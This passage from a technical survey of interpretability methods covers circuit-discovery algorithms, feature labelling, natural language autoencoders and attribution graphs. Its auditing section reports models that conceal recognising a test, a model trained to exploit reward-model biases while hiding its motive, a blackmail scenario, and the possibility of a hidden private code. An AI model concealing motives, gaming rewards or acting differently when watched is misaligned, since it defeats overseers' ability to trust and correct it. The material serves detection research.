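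$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{11}\big[36(1+13\ell) + (13+13\ell)\big] + 157 = 32{,}491$$

Testing each connection separately takes one forward pass (one run of the model) per connection for each pair of prompts. A thousand pairs would need over 32 million passes. ACDC avoids some of these passes by skipping nodes it has cut off. But the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components, and the same counting method gives about 1.6 million connections for Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads.

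Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when an activation changes slightly. A single backward pass, the calculation that developers use in training, gives the gradient for every activation in the model. If $z_u$ is the output of component $u$ on the original prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the contrasting one, the estimated effect of patching the connection from $u$ to $v$ is

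$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the score $L$ with respect to the input of $v$. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion: the size of the change multiplied by the slope at the starting point. Neel Nanda proposed the idea, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to every connection and kept the ones with the largest scores. They called this edge attribution patching, or EAP.

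Linear estimates are poor when the score changes nonlinearly. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the true patching effects and were on average about twice as large as those effects. An estimate can also be zero when the true effect is large, because the score's gradient is zero at the original prompt. This always happens if the score is the KL divergence from the intact model, which is at its minimum there.

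Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with flat spots by averaging the slope at several points between the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, scores a connection as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the original and contrasting prompts. They use $m = 5$. The blended inputs correspond to no actual text, but the model can still process them.

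The benefit of EAP-IG was greatest on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". EAP gave a low score to the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP block, though little else works without it. Many of the heads EAP chose had no input from the rest of the circuit, and once the team removed such disconnected parts, its circuits of 100 and 200 connections were empty. EAP-IG kept the connection. On IOI, neither method did well with the logit difference as the score. Their circuits levelled off at about 60 per cent of the model's performance, while circuits chosen by exact patching quickly passed 80 per cent.

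Relevance patching, or *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. During the backward pass, RelP treats attention weights, the scaling factor in layer normalisation and part of each activation function as constants, which makes those steps linear and the result less noisy. On 100 pairs of IOI prompts, the correlation with exact patching for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

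The cost of scoring every connection in GPT-2 small on one pair of prompts is roughly:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 32,493 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| RelP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 7 | 5 |

If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, attribution patching and RelP are about 8,000 times faster than exact patching, and EAP-IG is about 1,900 times faster.

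### Recovering circuits that people found

The earliest way to grade these methods was to treat published circuits as the right answer. Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and calculated the area under the resulting curve of true against false positives. This is roughly the chance that a method ranks a connection from the published circuit above one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. ACDC's score depended heavily on what the team measured and on the replacement values:

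| Task | KL divergence, contrasting prompt | Task's own score, contrasting prompt | Task's own score, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Reversing a list (compiled model) | – | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The last row is the most worrying because the compiled model's correct circuit is known, and the choice of replacement value alone took ACDC from much worse than guessing to perfect. On a model with an unknown circuit, nobody could tell which of the two results they had. *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Atkinson and Prakash, 2024), a set of course notes, reports an overall score of 0.596 for ACDC, below the 0.692 of an older method that uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. Atkinson thinks ACDC became well known mostly because it presented circuit discovery as a task that software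 could do and researchers could score.

ACDC did better than two other methods on a test for spurious circuits. Conmy and colleagues scrambled a network's weights so that it could no longer do the task, then ran all three methods on it. The other two still found small subgraphs that appeared to perform the task in some settings, but ACDC did not.

EAP matched the published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, even though its estimates are crude. A method can rank connections well as long as it gets the largest effects roughly in order. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone.

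Closely matching a published circuit doesn't guarantee that a new one reproduces the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's circuits could share most of their components with the hand-made ones and still fail, because a few missing connections can matter more than all the others. The published circuit can also be wrong. In the Python documentation task, ACDC left out two heads that turned out to be irrelevant, and showed where another head belonged that the original researchers had added only later. Newer methods are still tested against the same published circuits. *IBCircuit* (2026) reports recovering the IOI circuit better than earlier methods but doing worse than ACDC on Greater-Than.

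### The localisation benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, mostly do without answer keys. They take four kinds of task (IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the ARC science questions) and models from GPT-2 small up to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method ranks the connections, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the ranking, from 0.1 per cent of the model to all of it. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the connections, scaled so that 1 matches the intact model and 0 means that nothing remains of the behaviour, the two scores are

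$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

A high CPR means that the circuits perform the task strongly. A low CMD means that they behave like the model, including its mistakes, which is usually what someone explaining the model wants. These are some of the original CMD results, where lower is better and a dash means that the method was too expensive to run:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder ARC questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
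|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

On Qwen, exact patching does far worse than the faster methods that approximate it. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, since it is so slow. It also tests each connection separately, and individual effects may not predict the effect of removing many connections at once. On a model the team trained to contain a known IOI circuit, exact patching scored 0.28 for recovering the right connections, compared with 0.44 for a random ranking and 0.81 for the best variant of EAP-IG.

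*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that followed. One team filtered out connections whose scores were positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others. Its CMD on IOI fell to 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen, but on the colour questions in Llama it was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. Another team averaged the rankings of four methods and raised the CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. A CPR that high means the circuits favoured the right name much more strongly than the model did, so it is doubtful evidence about the model.

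The newest comparison, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026), deals with the problem of testing parts one at a time. In GPT-2 small, patching the backup name-movers had an effect of 0.74 on the IOI score, while patching the main name-movers had an effect of only 0.14. When the team held a sample of later heads at their normal values, so that those heads could not compensate, the main name-movers ranked first, with an effect of 1.16 against 0.60 for the backups.

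Their method, JuntaLearner, therefore patches whole sets of heads. It gives each head a chance of being selected, draws sets at random, and raises the chances of heads in the sets that do the most damage. The sets start large, to catch heads that matter only together, and then shrink. On MIB's public test data, one run without tuning had a better CMD than the published circuits of Matryoshka Attribution, another 2026 method. Removing JuntaLearner's circuits also reduced task performance more, and a larger share of the damage was specific to the task.

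Vaidyanathan and colleagues also object to how MIB weights circuit sizes. Half of a CMD score comes from circuits that contain more than half the model, where almost any ranking works. A method could fail completely on every circuit below 3 per cent of the model and still score about 0.03. Conmy and colleagues' version of the hand-made IOI circuit has 1,041 connections, about 3 per cent of the model's total. The low numbers in the table are therefore weak evidence that a method finds circuits small enough for a person to study.

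### Letting software propose the behaviours

All these methods require someone to think of a behaviour and write contrasting prompts, and the contrast partly defines the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the contrasting prompt replaces a name with a random one, the method will find a circuit for preferring the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

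In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this dependence. They trained sparse autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M and used the autoencoders' features as nodes. Because an autoencoder never reproduces an activation perfectly, they kept the error as a separate node so that the graph still accounts for everything the model computes. They scored features and connections by attribution patching with integrated gradients.

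They first tested the method on subject-verb agreement, using sentences that people had chosen. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. These figures leave out the first layers, and error nodes carry part of the effect. For a case study of sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, few enough to annotate them all. The resulting circuit was readable, but its faithfulness was only 0.21. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the end of the clause between subject and verb, and others promote the matching verb form.

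Reading the features did have a practical use. The team trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using data in which gender always matched profession. A person then looked through the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed to concern gender. This raised accuracy on balanced data from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, and choosing which features to remove required no examples that separated gender from profession.

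To find behaviours without human help, Marks and colleagues used a clustering method by Eric Michaud and others to sort the model's predictions into groups, and treated each group as a behaviour. Ordinary text has no ready-made contrasting prompt, so they estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. This produced circuits for thousands of behaviours. The pipeline is entirely unsupervised, so that count includes circuits whether or not anyone has examined them. The circuit described in detail above was for a behaviour that people had picked. At 86 nodes each, a thousand circuits would require a person to annotate 86,000 nodes.

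A cluster may also contain more than one behaviour, and a faithfulness score won't show this. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits comprising 5 per cent of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic but 0.04 on IOI, so the two tasks evidently need different parts of the model. A circuit found from an equal mixture of the tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.84 on IOI. Someone with only the mixed data would have found a faithful circuit and had no sign that it combined two mechanisms.

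### What goes wrong in practice

Choosing the threshold is the most visible problem. In the IOI run that kept nine heads, $\tau$ was 0.0575. None of the nine was a negative name-mover, because a search for parts that support the right answer tends to discard parts that oppose it. At a threshold of 0.004, ACDC kept 443 connections and included the negative heads, but also several heads that Wang and colleagues did not mention. The output does not show which version is the circuit. A common solution is to fix the faithfulness instead. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies EAP-IG to models of up to 4 billion parameters, takes the smallest circuit that reaches 85 per cent faithfulness. This makes the choice repeatable, but the 85 per cent target is also arbitrary.

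It also relies on faithfulness to identify the better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each discovery method 30 times per task and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. In some pairs, the circuit with higher faithfulness did worse on held-out tests, so a researcher choosing by faithfulness, the usual score, would have discarded the better circuit.

Different methods often identify different parts as important. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, and that the two methods' scores for the same components had a correlation of just 0.36. Both methods approximate patching, so a researcher can check the components they score differently by patching them exactly, which is practical for a few dozen. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit that runs many of these methods in a common format, reports recovery of the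 behaviour, overlap and usefulness in applications separately, because a circuit can do well on one and badly on another.

Most automated methods also merge the positions in a prompt. Wang and colleagues described heads that act at the second "John" or at the final "to", but a standard automated graph has one node per head for the entire sentence. Conmy and colleagues merged positions to save time. In the Python documentation task, this hid that one head does two different jobs at two positions. Merging would also have hidden the differences between Nainani and colleagues' three circuits, which all use the same heads. Marks and colleagues had to add up effects across positions for their automatic clusters, because a given position has no consistent meaning across ordinary text.

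When prompts share a template, the search can treat word positions separately. Chris Mathwin and others used ACDC with separate nodes for several words to study how GPT-2 small completes "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't" with "she". An MLP block at the word "is" had more incoming connections than any other node, which would have been easy to miss in a manual search. They still had to inspect attention patterns and patch further paths by hand to work out how information about the name reached the end of the sentence.

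ACDC leaves that work of explanation to people, or now to AI agents. An unlabelled graph of the IOI heads would not have led researchers to the prompts that repeat "Mary".

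## Describing features and activations in bulk

Labelling software writes a description for every neuron or feature in a model, even if no one knows which behaviour it contributes to, whereas ACDC searches for the parts behind one behaviour. Newer tools describe any single activation that a researcher selects.

### Labelling neurons

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern in 2023, when they had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. Most later work follows the same steps:

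1. Run the model on a large sample of text and collect the passages that excite the neuron most.
2. Show a language model these passages, with the neuron's activation marked at each token, and ask for a short description.
3. Give a language model the description and some further passages, without the activations, and have it predict the activation at every token.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

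Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but only a little over 1,000 of the labels, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, like the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, and no short description fits them. The procedure also starts from the strongest activations, so a label can miss what the neuron does when it activates less strongly.

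Even a label with a high score can be wrong, because the test can't distinguish what a unit responds to from something that usually accompanies it. Bills and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) later pointed it out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. For example, if a neuron responds to numbered paragraphs but is labeled "legal contracts", predictions based on the label will be good on a sample where most numbered paragraphs come from contracts, but will fail on a cookbook.

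### From neurons to dictionary features

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly to get units with a single meaning. An autoencoder with $m$ features approximates an activation $h$ as

$$\hat h = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(h)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(h)$ is its strength on this input (zero for nearly all features), and $b$ is a constant. A common training objective is to minimise

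$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(h)$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activation, and the second penalises using many features at once. Neither term rewards features that a person can name, so the labels still have to come from the four steps above.

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. These totals overstate the coverage, because about 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The remaining features also left gaps. The model could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them, so the lack of a feature for a topic does not show that the model lacks information about it.

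The labels are often too loose. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an AI agent revise first-draft labels for features of Gemma 2, a family of open Google models. For each candidate label, the agent wrote 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, checked the activations, and revised the label. One draft label referred to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the feature responded mainly to informal French. For another feature, quite different labels did equally well, and the agent reported that the feature had no single meaning.

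A revised label ranked first for 64 to 83 per cent of features, depending on the language model used. This is weak evidence that revising helps, because each draft was compared with up to four revisions, and if all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80 per cent of the time by chance. The individual corrections are better evidence.

### Checking a sample of labels

Anyone who plans to rely on a set of labels can check some of them by hand, measuring each label's precision and recall. Precision is the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature, and recall is the share of passages activating the feature that fit the label.

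Suppose the label is "informal French". A tester collects 100 passages of informal French and 1,000 random passages of other text, and finds the feature active on 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. Precision is 80/100, or 80 per cent. Recall looks just as good, since 80 of the 100 active passages are French. But informal French is much rarer in ordinary text than in this test set. If it makes up one passage in 1,000, a million passages would give:

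| Passages | Number | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Informal French | 1,000 | 800 |
| Everything else | 999,000 | 19,980 |

Precision is still 80 per cent, but recall is 800/20,780, so the label accounts for only about 4 per cent of the times the feature is active.

If a feature is also active on 2 per cent of text that doesn't fit its label, a balanced test of 12 prompts that fit and 12 that don't would probably miss this, because the feature has a 78 per cent chance ($0.98^{12}$) of staying inactive on 12 random passages of that text. A better way to measure recall is to draw passages at random from all those on which the feature is active, at every strength, and count how many fit the label. If nearly all the misfits are weak activations, the label may still be good enough for strong ones, but the tester should report the two separately. The tester should also set the threshold for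 "active" beforehand, and whoever decides whether a passage fits the label shouldn't see the activations.

The labels to check should be a random sample too, because interesting features tend to have unusually clear labels. If 35 of 50 randomly chosen labels pass, the share for the whole dictionary is about 70 per cent, give or take 13 points. That margin depends on the number of labels checked and hardly at all on the size of the dictionary, so 50 labels can give a rough estimate even for a dictionary of 34 million.

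### Natural language autoencoders

A dictionary feature gets its label once, and the same label serves for every prompt. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published by Anthropic in May, instead generate a new description for each activation. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

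- The verbaliser turns an activation into text. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation inserted where the vector for a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages.
- The reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. It is a copy of the model cut off after layer $\ell$, the layer that the activation came from.

Training tries to make the rebuilt activation match the original. If $V(h)$ is the verbaliser's distribution over descriptions of $h$, and $R(z)$ is the activation that the reconstructor builds from description $z$, the error is

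$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)} \big[\, \|h - R(z)\|^2 \,\big]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser can't, because its output is a sequence of sampled words and gradients don't pass through the sampling. It learns by reinforcement instead: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

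$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Unmodified copies of the model produced nonsense, because the verbaliser had never been given a late-layer activation in place of a word. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained both copies on these guesses. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The training objective doesn't require readable English, and in early runs without the warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from its style prevent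 this.

### How accurate the descriptions are

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks with known answers, such as working out a user's occupation from hints in the prompt. Scores on all five rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the score for the Opus 4.6 descriptions rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The team concede that a language model could do well on all of these tasks by reading the prompt. The scores are therefore useful for comparing NLAs, but they don't show that an NLA finds information that can't be inferred from the prompt.

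The two copies might also have developed a private code, with information in the word order or phrasing that a reader wouldn't notice. The team shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. So the reconstructor mostly uses the ordinary meaning of the text.

The team also tested whether the described content affects the output. Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference between them to the model's residual stream. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house". But when they replaced the original activation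 with the rebuilt one, the rhyme didn't change, so the description captures only part of whatever encodes the planned rhyme.

Many of the statements are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details. A typical error was to name a particular Korean royal chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records but never mentioned that chronicle. True claims tended to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell which individual claims were true. Anthropic's auditors therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

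These error rates cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody has comparable rates for claims about the model's reasoning, which are what NLAs are built to provide.

### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audit of Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model wrote any of it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The auditors suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found some. This is the strongest of the case studies because the confirming evidence doesn't depend on the NLA.

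In another case, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the sum while reading the question and relied on that result, and an attribution graph supported this account.

The auditors also looked for signs that the model recognised a test without mentioning it. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports flags on 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned a test. It also reports flags on 26 per cent of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1 per cent of real conversations. Steering the model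 towards treating a prompt as a test raised the rate, and steering it away lowered the rate. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

The measure also missed suspicions that the model stated outright. In a blackmail scenario, the model wrote that it might be in a test, and it did so more often than the NLA flagged this suspicion. The 50 tokens often fell outside the remark, and even descriptions of tokens right beside it didn't mention a test. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that the model believes a scenario is real.

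In a more controlled trial, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an AI auditor could discover a hidden motive that earlier researchers had trained into a version of Haiku 3.5. Those researchers had first trained the model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, and auditors with other tools less than 3 per cent.

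The sparse autoencoder in this trial had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the biases, presumably because its training text didn't include the invented documents. The NLA's training text didn't include them either, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so it had the knowledge in its weights. An NLA trained on a later layer revealed individual biases without the motive. Auditors who could search the documents from the first stage of training did well by searching alone, and the NLA didn't help them.

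Compute limits how much of a transcript an audit can cover. Training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens.

### What good reconstruction proves

Šekrst and Geld object to the training criterion because a false text can identify the activation for the reconstructor as well as a true one can, just as a nickname can pick out a person without describing them. They also question the evidence that the model believes it is being tested, since steering and realistic prompts would change the rate in the same way if the activation represented only that the prompt looks artificial.

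Two experiments in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) support the first objection. The true description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat fluent alternatives with one, two or four of its claims made false only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tampers with the warm start for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by making Claude's guesses deliberately false. The finished NLA still reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, although only 0.7 per cent of its claims about the text were true. Even the normal NLA's share of true claims fell from 21 per cent after the warm start to 7.6 per cent at the end of training. FVE probably stays high because reconstruction depends mostly on the last passage of a description, which usually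 quotes the final word of the text correctly. An NLA trained to write only that passage reached an FVE of 0.67.

Training removed content that served no purpose. When the researchers had Claude include a love of Carthage in every guess, nearly all mention of it disappeared within 200 steps. The Opus 4.6 descriptions are also far more accurate than those for Qwen, even though their FVE is lower, at 0.61. The Qwen results therefore show that a high FVE is no reason to think descriptions are true, but not that descriptions of large models are mostly false.

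Bazzani and Dan Mossing, who was on the original team, worked on the problem in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They rewarded true claims and penalized false ones, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vaguer. For a passage about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA had named two wrong universities, and the new one described a "likely university setting". Applying the reward only for 50 steps at the end made checkable claims substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere. But the judge could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations, and it ignored claims about the model's inner state.

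Their tests also give the best evidence that descriptions can contain information the model doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or a writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, it did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. Other results support the critics. The ability to name the method behind a mathematical answer peaked early in training and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving.

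### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from July 2026, gives a cheaper readout for any prompt: a ranked list of single words for each position and layer. The older logit lens gets such a list by applying the model's final matrix $W_U$ directly to an earlier layer's activation, as if every layer used the same coordinates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* corrects for the change in coordinates with an average effect measured over 1,000 prompts:

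$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$t'$ ranges over position $t$ and all later ones, so the list contains words that the activation tends to make the model output now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. The basic method can't name a concept that takes more than one token to write.

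An outside attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2 failed. The logit lens was better at recovering the model's next word at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It was also better at recovering words up to five positions later, where the Jacobian lens should have an advantage. However, the attempt used at most 150 text samples to compute the Jacobian lens's average, and the logit lens was already known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The result doesn't contradict the findings on Claude, but it suggests that the Jacobian lens may not be better on small models.

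### What the descriptions leave out

A good description identifies what an activation represents, but seldom explains how the model computed it or how later layers use it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured how much this omission matters for explaining behaviour. Three of the four authors had also worked on NLAs.

Karvonen and colleagues used an AI agent to find odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and trace its causes by editing the prompt. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in one of 30. A second AI system then read the original conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Giving it labelled sparse-autoencoder features, NLA descriptions, or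 answers from a model trained to answer questions about activations did not improve its predictions.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA text stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair as a test of the tools, because editing the prompt can reveal the causes of all these behaviours, and auditors mostly want NLAs for cases where that doesn't work.

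Karvonen and colleagues also doubt that an NLA was needed to suggest the causes in the NLA case studies. They described four of the behaviours, including the switch to Russian and the rigged calculator, to two Claude models that predate the NLA paper. For each behaviour, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. An NLA's description could still help an auditor choose among the guesses, or notice something odd in a transcript that nobody had thought to question.

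Even a perfect set of labels for GPT-2 small, which might include "repeated name" and "Mary", wouldn't show that the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit use the repetition to turn attention away from "John". Attribution graphs recover some of these connections between features, one prompt at a time.

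## Tracing individual computations in production models

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether the usual circuit analysis methods still work on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small.

### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

The team used four-option exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. To answer one, a model has to know which option is right and also give its letter. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla got 32 per cent right when the team scored the text of the answers, but only 26 per cent, about the same as guessing, when it had to give a letter. The 70-billion-parameter version got 68 per cent by letter. The team studied how this model gets from the right option to the right letter, but not how it knows which option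 is right.

Because the logits are a sum, researchers could calculate how much each component adds directly to the right letter's logit. Just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) made up 80 per cent of the positive contributions, and patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's accuracy. Some of these are "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and copy it. Content gatherer heads, like those Merullo and colleagues described in GPT-2 Medium, direct their attention by bringing information from the text of that option to the end of the prompt.

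The team then tried to identify the features that the correct letter heads use. Three dimensions of the heads' query and key vectors were enough for these questions, and in those dimensions the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron. The corners might represent positions in a list, such as "first item" and "second item", in which case the labels themselves shouldn't matter.

Changing the punctuation or deleting the introductory sentence made little difference. But when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did badly and the heads hardly contributed. The heads evidently respond partly to an item's place in the list and partly to the particular letters. The standard tools could locate the important components in a very large model, but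 the explanation of those components only partly held outside the usual format.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, replaced heads and blocks with features as the units of a circuit. Their method starts with a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation, whereas a transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts its output, so it can stand in for the block. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

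$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{k\to\ell}\, a_k$$

Here $\hat y_\ell$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$, $a_k$ holds the strengths of the features that read from layer $k$, and $W_{k\to\ell}$ is a learned matrix. As with an autoencoder, training penalises both prediction errors and the use of many features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

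Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" that roughly copies the original. In an 18-layer test model, the copy's top prediction matched the original's on only half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest cases. Researchers therefore correct the copy for each prompt. They add the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction as an error node, and they freeze the attention weights and layer normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected copy reproduces the original output exactly, but only on that prompt.

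Freezing also makes the direct effects between features linear. If feature $s$ has strength $a_s$, its effect on a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$, through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The total input to $t$, before its activation threshold, is the sum of the arrows into it. Error nodes have arrows out but none in, so nobody can trace an effect back beyond them.

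Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The default pruning removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. That often leaves hundreds of nodes, which researchers group by hand into "supernodes" of features with similar roles. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method good enough to replace this manual grouping. Birardi and Paulo (2025) have since worked on automating the interpretation in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*.

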